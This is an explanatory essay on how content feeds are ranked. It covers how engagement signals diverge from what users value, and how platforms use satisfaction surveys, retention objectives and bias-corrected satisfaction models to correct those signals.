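# Satisfaction surveys and retention objectives as corrections to engagement signals, in content feeds and for generated images, music and stories

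## How feeds are ranked, and why watching is not the same as valuing

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Recommender systems produce YouTube's homepage, the For You feed on the social network X and the suggested songs in a streaming app. They learn mostly from engagement signals, which are records of actions such as clicking, liking, sharing or spending time watching an item. Platforms collect these records in huge quantities at almost no cost. But people do plenty of things they later wish they hadn't, and platforms record those actions in the same way as any others.

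Platforms have tried two main corrections to engagement signals. Some ask a small sample of users how satisfied they were, train a model to predict everyone else's answer, and use the prediction in ranking. Others optimise for whether people come back. In principle, either correction could also help train systems that generate images, music and stories, since those systems need a signal of what people value.

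### From catalogue to feed

No platform can score its whole catalogue each time someone opens the app, so ranking happens in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one model that generates candidates and a separate model that ranks them. The first stage narrows millions of videos to hundreds, according to lecture slides by del Río (2016), *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*. X's candidates are posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a machine-learning search finds elsewhere on the network, according to the description the company published with its code (X, 2026).

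The ranking stage then predicts several behaviours for each candidate. X's code, which the company released in January 2026 according to the trade publication PPC Land, uses a transformer (the kind of neural network behind large language models) to estimate the probability that this user will like, reply to, repost or click on this post. A value formula turns those estimates into one number. X gives its formula as a weighted sum:

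score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Suppose a click has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. Post A has a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.40. Post B has a 15% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.55 and ranks higher in the feed. Halving the weight on replies makes the two posts tie at 0.35, and cutting it further puts A first. The order depends on how much someone decides a reply is worth, even when the posts and the user stay the same.

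Real formulas are messier. The best public overview is by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, who wrote up a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. They report that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent adjustments. They also report no consensus on how to find the weights that would keep users coming back. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and past data carry biases that are hard to remove credibly. (Much of their evidence is participants' testimony or leaked Facebook documents, which is worth remembering when their numbers come up below.)

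### Four things a platform might measure

Engagement, satisfaction, retention and item quality often travel together, which is why people use the words loosely. The hard cases pull them apart.

*Engagement* is the action a user takes on an item. Someone who watches a video to the end at one in the morning is recorded as fully engaged, even if they then wish they had gone to bed.

*Satisfaction* is the user's own judgement of what they got. A platform can ask users about one video they just watched (an item-level survey), or about a session or the platform as a whole (a user-level survey). Someone with a leaking tap might find the answer forty seconds into a twelve-minute tutorial and close the app to fix it. That viewer may be delighted, but the watch record would look as if they had rejected the video.

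*Retention* is whether, or how often, a user returns over a stated period. Platforms measure it in daily or monthly active users, or in sessions. Retention is harder to fake than a click, but Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. A user who opens an app every morning because their football club posts nowhere else counts as retained, even if the app annoys them.

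*Item quality* is a score that does not depend on who is viewing the item, such as a spam or informativeness score. It may be assigned by paid raters or by a classifier trained on their labels. YouTube gives a hard case in its public account of its recommendations. A viewer may sincerely report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. Measuring satisfaction more accurately would not change that.

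### Four ways to "maximise" a metric

Critics say that platforms maximise engagement, and executives reply that they maximise long-term value. Both can be right, because a metric can serve as an objective at four different levels. The scheme comes from Cunningham and colleagues:

| Level | What it decides | Time scale | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Targets for the company or a team | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that break policy |
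| Holdout goal | Whether a team's accumulated changes helped | Usually 6–12 months | Change in impressions, daily users, quality |
| Launch test | Whether one change goes live | Usually 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Term in the value formula | The order of items in one feed | Every time the feed loads | Predicted click, predicted quality |

The two middle levels rely on experiments. In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to the old system or the new one and compares the results. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. A holdout runs the same randomized comparison for months, keeping one group of users on an older system while everyone else receives the updates, so that slow effects have time to appear.

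The length of an experiment can reverse its result. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. After one month those users were more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A launch decision at the usual two weeks would probably have favoured dropping the quality terms. YouTube saw the same pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. YouTube itself reported an eventual gain of 0.5% over two and a half months.

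Both methods compare only what the platform records, so neither measures whether users are better off. A holdout that tracks only watch time will not measure regret, however long it runs. The long-running experiments in the workshop paper also covered only viewers, so they did not measure effects on the people who make the videos.

A company can have different objectives at different levels without contradicting itself. Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land that the company's stated objective is long-term user value, which it judges by whether people return and feel the platform delivered, and that no single metric below that is a good indicator of value. A claim about what YouTube maximises is therefore hard to assess until the speaker specifies the level. Retention is a natural company goal, but it is hard to use in a ranking formula because it depends on a user's whole history rather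 than one video. Ranking by long-term reward is an attempt to address this problem.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube made the best-known change of objective in March 2012. Until then, it chose related and recommended videos by how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped past the channel. In another post that year explaining the shift, YouTube conceded that the old design rewarded videos for attracting clicks, including from viewers who then stopped watching.

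YouTube later gave the example of a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it has them. The video shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and the next suggestion is another fan doing the same. Each misleading video gets a click even though it disappoints the viewer, so ranking by clicks moves these videos up.

Ranking by watch time fixes this particular fault. By 2016, YouTube's ranking objective was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression (one showing of a thumbnail), according to a company paper quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017). Suppose 20% of people shown the bedroom video click on it and watch for two minutes on average, which gives 0.4 minutes per impression. If 10% click on the real highlights and watch for nine minutes on average, that gives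 0.9 minutes. The highlights therefore rank first by watch time, though the bedroom video would rank first by clicks.

YouTube's switch to optimising watch time was a company goal as well as a change to the formula. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told Businessworld that views fell by almost 20% in a day, and that the second-largest rise in watch time in the site's history followed. Most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear, which is decent evidence that viewers gained something. The rise in watch time is weaker evidence, since YouTube was now optimising for it. Cunningham and colleagues also credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention, but the YouTube account they cite for this reports the drop in views and gives no retention figure.

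Goodrow had objected that clicks did not show whether anyone watched the video. Watch time had a similar fault, because it did not show whether viewers were glad to have watched. YouTube's account gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A YouTube employee also conceded, according to Social Media Today, that spending more time on a video does not necessarily mean feeling good about it afterwards. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The company now uses the term "valued watch time" for time spent on videos that the viewer rates four or five stars out of five.

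Watch time does not distinguish interest from what Zou and colleagues call *tolerance*, in which a person starts a video out of curiosity, realises that they are not interested, and keeps watching anyway. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. The researchers then ran an A/B test on a video platform with millions of users, in which they stopped treating signs of tolerance as ordinary interest. Next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. The researchers acknowledge that this increase is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if some watching leaves viewers worse off.

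### When impulse and reflection disagree about continuing

People can keep watching something they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in their model aims only to make users happy, but it still goes wrong because it infers their preferences from their behaviour.

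The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and the authors count its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities then determine what happens in a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
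- q, the *span*, is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more. With probability 1 − q it is done and gains nothing further.
- p, the *moreishness*, is the chance that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 is done, on average 1/(1 − q) items, and each is worth v̄ − W. In the second phase the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to hook system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Putting the phases together:

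expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all of this. If the expected utility is negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Now put in numbers. Let W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants ten items on average, and let the platform's content become steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Session length (items) | Utility to the user |
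|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| above about 0.91 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that judges success by session length will appear to be succeeding until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

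Sessions can also average 19 items with p at zero, if q rises to about 0.947 so that system 2 itself stays interested for longer. Utility is then 19 instead of 1, but the platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

Engagement and utility can also diverge without any impulse being involved. Content can hold people longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have done. With p = 0, a short course with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.9 gives ten items and a utility of 20, while a padded one with v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.95 gives twenty items and a utility of 10. The authors prove that whenever the engagement-maximising content is strictly worse for the user, it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and lower value, or both.

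Moreish content can raise utility in the model, since catchy content is often better content too. Suppose that v̄ rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.9. Utility climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 near p = 0.68, then falls to zero near p = 0.95. Engagement keeps climbing over that whole range, to about 29.5 items. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

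This is a theory with no data behind its parameters. It leaves out habit formation, and it assumes that items are statistically alike and that users can predict how a visit will go. Its narrower conclusion, which I think is hard to avoid, is that a platform cannot tell what users value from in-session behaviour alone, even if it sincerely wants to.

### Enrichment, temptation and what else the user could be doing

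The two-system model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask instead which item they pick. Each item has an *enrichment*, the value a particular user would truly get from it, and a *temptation*, its pull on that user regardless of value. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

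where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment in the moment. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

The important addition is the outside option, which is whatever the user could do off the platform. One of the authors ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", a film of nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix, and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight. The alternatives had changed, though presumably the viewer's taste had not. Recommending an enriching item achieves nothing unless the person chooses it over everything else available.

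The authors illustrate this with a would-be gambler and a student avoiding revision. Here are made-up numbers for their cases, with λ = 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Off the platform: exam revision | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

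If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the informational video fails because gambling has the higher choice score, and the user ends up with 0. The popular science show scores higher than gambling and gives the user 5. Cat videos also score higher than gambling but give the user only 1, and if the platform shows all three videos together, the user chooses the cat videos. An extra recommendation can therefore do harm, which is impossible in the standard theory, where people ignore options that are worse for them.

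The best recommendation for the student is the informational video, because they will choose to go back to revising instead of watching it, and revising gets them 9. The popular science show would keep them from revising and leave them 4 worse off.

These cases lead to the optimal rule, which is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment. This is the item's enrichment multiplied by the chance that the user picks it, plus the average enrichment of the outside options multiplied by the chance that the user does not. Ranking by enrichment alone ignores how likely the user is to pick the item, and ranking by clicks ignores enrichment. To use the rule, a platform must know something about its users' lives elsewhere, which the authors suggest learning through brief surveys.

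They have tested the rule only in simulation, with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, where it beat four simpler rules. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, because it kept people away from something worse. But the simulated users behave as the model assumes, so these tests could hardly have shown it to be wrong. They also ran a test with real ratings from the film site MovieLens, but they simulated the clicks and assumed that temptation plays no part in ratings. They limit the model to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to play. In a scrolling feed, seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

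### What short-term engagement bias is

Both models describe the same kind of error, short-term engagement bias. It occurs when items are ranked by immediate behaviour and that behaviour departs from what users value on reflection or over time. For one user and two items, this means predicted behaviour puts A above B, but the user would put B above A after thinking it over or seeing how things turned out.

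This definition excludes several related problems. A wrongly predicted click is a prediction error, whereas short-term engagement bias would remain even if every prediction were correct. The case of the contented flat-Earth viewer is a problem of item quality. A platform that knowingly trades its users' interests for advertising revenue has a problem of incentives, which better measurement will not fix.

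What people value on reflection can also differ from what proves valuable over time. Someone may find a language lesson a chore, give it three stars that evening, and find it useful on a trip six months later. Surveys and retention both measure value indirectly. Surveys mostly capture the first kind, and retention is at best weak evidence of the second.

### Does behaviour reveal preference better than talk?

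The definition assumes that what people say on reflection can correct what they do. Economists have long had a reason to doubt this. Under the principle of revealed preference, choices are better evidence than answers, because people have to give something up when they choose but not when they answer a question. On this view, the renter who never watched the "Lawrence of Arabia" DVD really wanted to be the sort of person who watches it. Survey answers also change with the wording of the question, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so it is unclear which answer would count as the true one.

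The best evidence for the objection is retention. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and the workshop participants reported that these users spent substantially less time and returned less often, with the effects lasting months or years. In published experiments from 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter's long-term chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If ranking by predicted engagement mostly showed people things they regret, one would expect them to drift away, but they return more often than users with chronological feeds.

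This evidence refutes the claim that engagement is worthless as a signal. It is less convincing against the concern that ranking is biased toward short-term engagement. The comparison group in those experiments used the full production ranking, which contains many terms besides predicted engagement, including quality terms. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, so its loss to engagement ranking shows only that some ranking is better than almost none.

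In the two-system model, users return as long as a visit is worth more than nothing to them. In the example above, the user with p = 0.9 still returns for a utility of 1, although 10 was available. If users can foresee how a visit will go, retention shows that they are better off with the feed than without it, but gives little indication of how far the feed falls short of the best one.

Behaviour also conflicts with what people say straight afterwards, and with their other behaviour. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as content gets closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with it more on average, even when they tell the company afterwards that they dislike it. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Scrolling and deleting an account are both choices, so assuming that choices reveal preferences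 doesn't settle which one reflects what the person prefers.

The remaining objection is that it is paternalistic to treat the reflective self as the real one. Anwar and colleagues reply that every ranking serves one self or the other, so ranking by clicks is a choice too, and that a platform could let users decide at the start. They add that users would always pick the reflective system, but this follows only because the reflective self makes the choice in their model. In practice, defaults will decide for nearly everyone, because few people use the controls they already have. Most platforms at the workshop put the share of users who use ranking controls, apart from following accounts, in single-digit percentages.

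Platforms still need behavioural data. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than observation does, too little to guide a platform on their own. They suggest using survey answers first as a check on engagement. The platform can keep relying on behaviour where changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, but should rely on it less where the two move in opposite directions.

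## What a satisfaction survey measures

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using survey answers as a check on engagement, which works only if the answers contain information that engagement lacks. There is some reason to think they do. In a paper co-written by staff of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that people use likes only to approve, whereas in a questionnaire they can also report dislike, and other users' answers don't influence theirs. But platforms use "satisfaction" for answers to very different questions, asked at very different moments.

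### The questions platforms ask

YouTube asks viewers to give a video they watched one to five stars, and then asks why they chose that rating. Someone who gives three stars to a 30-minute video and five stars to a 12-minute one has 42 minutes of watch time but only 12 minutes of valued watch time, because a three-star rating is too low to count.

Valued watch time leaves out watching that people rate poorly, but it still favours long videos. The viewer with the leaking tap might give the tutorial five stars but would add only forty seconds to the total. A pleasant forty-minute video rated four stars would add sixty times as much.

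An earlier YouTube survey used words instead of stars. Arab News carried a report on it, apparently from late 2017, which said that YouTube had begun using the answers in its recommendations that January. One version asked people to judge a video from the past week and gave them five options, with "one of the best" and "great" at the top, "about average" in the middle and "one of the worst" at the bottom. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, said he got the idea after watching particularly good videos, such as a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, and realising that nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he liked them. YouTube also began to give less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people press for many different reasons.

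In 2019 Facebook chose a different question, "Is this post worth your time?" It began using the answers to rank links in May and photos and videos in August, according to Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*. Because the question mentions time, a careful respondent would compare the post with whatever else they could have been doing, which is the outside option in the previous section's models. Facebook also asked people which friends they were closest to and how important particular groups were to them. Those answers measure relationships rather than the value of individual posts.

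Other surveys are about what people don't want. For example, *USM* (2024) describes questions placed in the feed to limit negative experiences, such as seeing inappropriate content. A platform could do well on that measure by showing harmless videos that nobody enjoyed.

Kuaishou's question is the most direct. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets users answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. They distinguish this from asking about interests, which they think captures longer-term tastes, and from asking about values.

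Meta blurs the first of those distinctions. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company says it asks some viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and trains a model on their answers. It then describes the model's output as the probability that a user "is satisfied" with the video, though the question is about fit. A keen baker may say that a bread video matches her interests perfectly and still be annoyed that the recipe doesn't work. In Meta's partial defence, its research found that a good match also involves factors such as mood and production style. That brings interest closer to satisfaction, but Meta still isn't asking whether the video was any good.

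Data from Meta's own researchers suggest that the difference matters. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, ran three surveys on a video feed in 18 countries and collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. One was the question about interests. Another was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third asked how likely people thought they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests. The order depended on the subject, however. For videos about things like learning and DIY, answers about returning followed worth more closely than interest (0.69 against 0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they followed interest more closely (0.65 against 0.51). If worth and interest were the same thing, the order should not flip. (These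 correlations are between users' average answers for each kind of content. Correlations between single answers about one video would probably be lower, because averaging removes some of the noise.)

Here are some invented but plausible answers to five of the questions:

| Video | Satisfied? | Matches your interests? | Worth your time? | Likely to return for more? | Good for the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
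| Dull tutorial that fixes a leaking tap | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bread recipe, once the loaf has failed to rise | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Funny clip, the fiftieth in a row at 1 a.m. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unsure |
| Flat-Earth video, watched by a believer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A platform that ranked by interests would drop the tap tutorial and promote the bad recipe, while ranking by the plain satisfaction question would keep showing people clips at one in the morning.

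### One video, one visit or the whole platform

These are all item-level surveys, but platforms also run user-level surveys, which ask about more than a single item. Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In 2023 YouTube asked users which problems they had noticed on its homepage that day, such as too many clickbait videos or too few videos on new topics. Meta has asked people whether they had experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the previous seven days. The broadest surveys ask how satisfied people are with the platform as a whole.

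A user-level survey can detect problems that item-level surveys miss. A party guest might truthfully rate every potato chip as tasty but still regret finishing the bowl. People also can't rate a video that the feed never showed them, so even perfect item ratings would not reveal that a feed had become too narrow.

Answers to broad survey questions barely change when the ranking does. In 2018 Facebook made a large change to its feed, reorganising it around what it called meaningful social interactions. A holdout test found that this increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A Facebook document from 2020 described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. Even when the answers do change, the platform can hardly tell which of the sixty videos someone saw that evening was responsible. One platform at the workshop suggested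 session-level surveys as a compromise, since they cover more than one item but are still about something recent.

### During the video, just after it or days later

The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished *experienced utility*, how good or bad something feels while it is happening, from *remembered utility*, how good or bad a person later judges it to have been. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial involved more pain in total, but most people chose to repeat it, seemingly because the milder ending improved their memory of the whole.

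Li, He and colleagues base Kuaishou's questionnaire on the theory of experienced utility. The question appears below the video as it plays, once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half the video. An answer can reveal boredom or a misleading title, even if the viewer goes on to watch to the end. But it can't take the ending into account. For example, seven seconds into a three-minute bread video, the viewer can't know whether it will include a usable recipe. The rule also excludes people who swipe away almost immediately, many of whom were presumably dissatisfied.

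Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed people just after a video. They selected videos at random, including ones that people had skipped, and showed a playable thumbnail as a reminder. This design covers the ending, includes people who left before it, and gives viewers little time to forget. But viewers are still in whatever mood the video put them in, and they can't yet judge its later effects, such as how tired they will be at work after watching at one in the morning, or how the bread they saw being made turns out when they bake it themselves.

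YouTube asks people about a video they watched in the last week, which gives them time to find out whether it was worth watching. Facebook had a similar reason for its "worth your time" surveys. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, writes that people mostly answer them outside their immediate reaction to a post, which gives a more complete picture of what they value. In the two-system model, a delay makes the answer more likely to come from the reflective self.

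If a platform waits before surveying people, they forget some of what they watched. A clip that cheered someone up on their commute may have been worth watching, even if they cannot remember it by Friday. If they then choose "about average", the platform cannot tell whether they found the clip mediocre or have forgotten it. Kahneman's result also suggests that a strong ending could earn a long, tedious video a better score than it deserves.

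A single survey answer cannot show *habituation*, the fading of enjoyment as something becomes familiar. A viewer might give five stars to their first prank video and three to their thirtieth. The platform would notice only if it compared that person's answers over time, or compared people who had seen many prank videos with people who had seen few. Even then, people may change what they mean by "great" as they get used to a feed, so their ratings could stay level while their enjoyment declined.

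Lasting worth is even harder for a survey to measure. The language lesson from the previous section may prove useful only long after a survey about the last week's videos. YouTube now tells creators that one of its algorithm's two goals is to maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction". Asking people about the last week's videos measures that well only if their opinions after a few days predict their opinions after months. They may well do so for comedy, but this is much less clear for education, health advice or anything else whose value depends on what happens afterwards.

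### Crowded scales and careless taps

Small changes in wording can make a scale more or less useful. Several workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get people to choose anything but four or five on a five-point scale. They also considered "worth your time" a low bar because in practice it did not separate posts that were somewhat worth the time from those that were very much worth it.

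Crowding is a particular problem for valued watch time. Suppose 70% of viewers give video A five stars and 20% give it four, while the shares are reversed for video B. Viewers prefer A, but if everyone watches both for the same length of time, 90% of each video's watch time counts as valued, so the two videos score the same. If nearly all watching in the catalogue earns four or five stars, valued watch time is close to ordinary watch time.

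A 2018 YouTube survey tried to keep answers from crowding at the positive end of the scale by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This scale separates videos people like from videos they love, but a slightly boring video and an infuriating one both get "not good". It is therefore better suited to finding the best videos than the ones people regret watching.

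Some people simply tap anything to make the question go away. If a fraction r of respondents choose at random between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", then:

observed share satisfied = (1 − r) × true share + r × ½

With r = 0.2, a video that satisfies 90% of viewers appears to satisfy 82%, and one that satisfies 60% appears to satisfy 58%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but the videos stay in the right order, and the platform can still detect the difference with enough answers.

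Careless answers can change how videos rank if some videos get more of them than others. Suppose a music video satisfies 80% of viewers, but 40% of respondents have it on in the background and tap yes or no at random. Its observed score is 68%. A cooking video that satisfies 70% of viewers, all of whom answer carefully, would rank above it, and collecting more answers would not correct the order.

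Platforms can reduce the damage from careless answers. Bakhshi and colleagues randomised the order of the options so that people who always tap the top one would not push the average in a single direction. Kuaishou's "uncertain" option lets people with no opinion say so. Platforms can also check that people understand the questions. Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight people in the United States, and seven of them reliably distinguished the question about returning from the ones about interests and time. Such interviews are a reasonable way to find confusing wording, but they are weak evidence of how people in the other 17 countries would understand the questions in translation.

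### "Do you like it?" and "Is it good for the world?"

People also answer differently when the question is about someone else. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and between answers about whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like these, partly because people can be reluctant to admit things about themselves.

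An indirect question, such as whether a post is "good for the world", also measures something different from whether a person likes it. Someone may love celebrity gossip and think the world would be better without it. Which question a platform should ask depends on whether it wants to know what that person values for themselves or what they would endorse as a citizen. Both answers can be accurate, so neither can be used to correct the other.

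In 2020, Facebook asked people whether a kind of post was good for the world. An internal document said the purpose was to support models that would demote unwanted content. Facebook trained one such model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", according to a news report that Gruber (2020) quotes. Former employees have claimed that the company chose this wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues explain why this might appeal to a platform, which can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. The answers still come from users, but the company has decided in advance roughly what it wants them to show.

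Even so, asking viewers whether a video is good for the world cannot replace checking its accuracy, because someone who believes the Earth is flat will sincerely say that a flat-Earth video is good for everyone.

### What agreement with behaviour can prove

Platforms often test a survey by comparing its answers with behaviour. Psychologists call this a test of *convergent validity*, the degree to which measures of related things correlate. Li, He and colleagues compared Kuaishou users' behaviour on videos they had rated with the same users' average behaviour. Behavioural signals were significantly above a user's average on videos the user called satisfying, and significantly below it on dissatisfying ones. Comparing each user with themselves is sensible because some people like almost everything. The researchers call the correlation strong, but give no coefficient in their discussion of it.

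Agreement between survey answers and behaviour is decent evidence that the answers are more than random taps. It does not show that the survey can correct engagement signals. If people always gave higher ratings to the videos they watched for longer, the survey would have perfect convergent validity, but ranking by predicted ratings would produce the same feed as ranking by predicted watch time, including every video that people watched for too long.

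A very low correlation is ambiguous too. Bakhshi and colleagues measured the *mutual information* between survey answers about returning and each engagement signal, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was below 0.15 for every signal. They conclude that the survey contains distinct information, though they acknowledge that surveys and behavioural records are different kinds of measurement. Random answers would also have almost no mutual information with behaviour, but these answers correlated with those to the other two surveys, which makes the conclusion more plausible.

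Their result and Kuaishou's can both be true, because two signals can agree on average and still often disagree about individual videos. Suppose half of all viewers are satisfied, and 6% of satisfied viewers press "like" compared with 2% of dissatisfied ones. Satisfied viewers are then three times as likely to press the button, so a comparison of averages would show a large difference. But 96% of viewers don't press it, which reveals very little about whether they are satisfied. The mutual information between likes and satisfaction is about 0.008 bits, whereas knowing for certain whether a viewer is satisfied would take 1 bit.

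Those disagreements are where a survey could be useful. YouTube reports that people are on average more satisfied with videos they share, but that some people share videos they rate one or two stars. It gives sharing less weight for those people. Meta found that its earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of only 48.3%, meaning that viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches.

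A better test of a survey is therefore whether the videos that people finish but rate poorly, or abandon but rate highly, have anything in common. If the disagreements are random, they are probably noise. If the poorly rated videos are mostly clickbait and the highly rated ones are mostly short and useful, the survey has captured something that watch time doesn't. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found a roughly similar pattern in which users were less likely than average to call posts with very high reach good for the world, and more likely to call them bad for it.

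## How a few answers become a score for every video

Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer it less than 2% of the time, according to Li, He and colleagues. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. A video with 50,000 views would have fewer than five answers on average, and a newly uploaded one would probably have none.

Surveying people more often would interrupt them when they opened the app to watch something. But platforms need a score for every candidate video each time a feed loads, so they train a satisfaction model on the answers they have and use it to predict the missing ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the same in principle as predicting a like. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop said they were already using item-level surveys.

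### How good the predictions are

One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which is weak. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, the model would put a random pair of answers in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Such a model can still be useful. Under the same assumption, the 10% of videos with the highest predictions would get answers averaging about a third of a standard deviation above the overall average. Careless survey answers also lower the correlation, so the model's correlation with people's real opinions may be higher than 0.2. Several platforms added that one model could perform quite differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

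A correlation between predicted and actual survey answers across all users can make a model look more useful than it is. Some people rate nearly everything highly. A model that had learned only who those people are would predict answers fairly well, but it would add the same amount to the score of every video in a person's feed, so it wouldn't change their order.

Much of a satisfaction model's apparent skill may come from knowing who is answering. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2025) trained one model on the user's history and context, with no information about the video being rated. It predicted survey answers as well as a model that had only the video's identity, its creator and how long the person had watched. Combining both kinds of information worked better than either alone, so the video also makes a difference.

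### Correcting for who answers

The people who answer are also a skewed sample. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a large recommendation platform where people answered roughly 2% of surveys. Response rates rose with satisfaction scores, so a model trained on the answers without correction would learn mostly from satisfied people.

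The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by one over the probability of getting it. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 people about a video:

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 800 | 200 |
| Share who answer | 5% | 40% |
| Answers | 40 | 80 |
| Satisfied answers | 16 (40%) | 64 (80%) |
| Weight of each answer | 20 | 2.5 |
| Satisfied people after weighting | 320 | 160 |

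The raw satisfaction rate is 80 out of 120, or 67%. After weighting, it is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. If the people who answered are typical of their group, 48% is the true rate. When training a satisfaction model, the platform multiplies the error on each answer by that answer's weight, so an error on a light user's answer counts eight times as much as one on a heavy user's.

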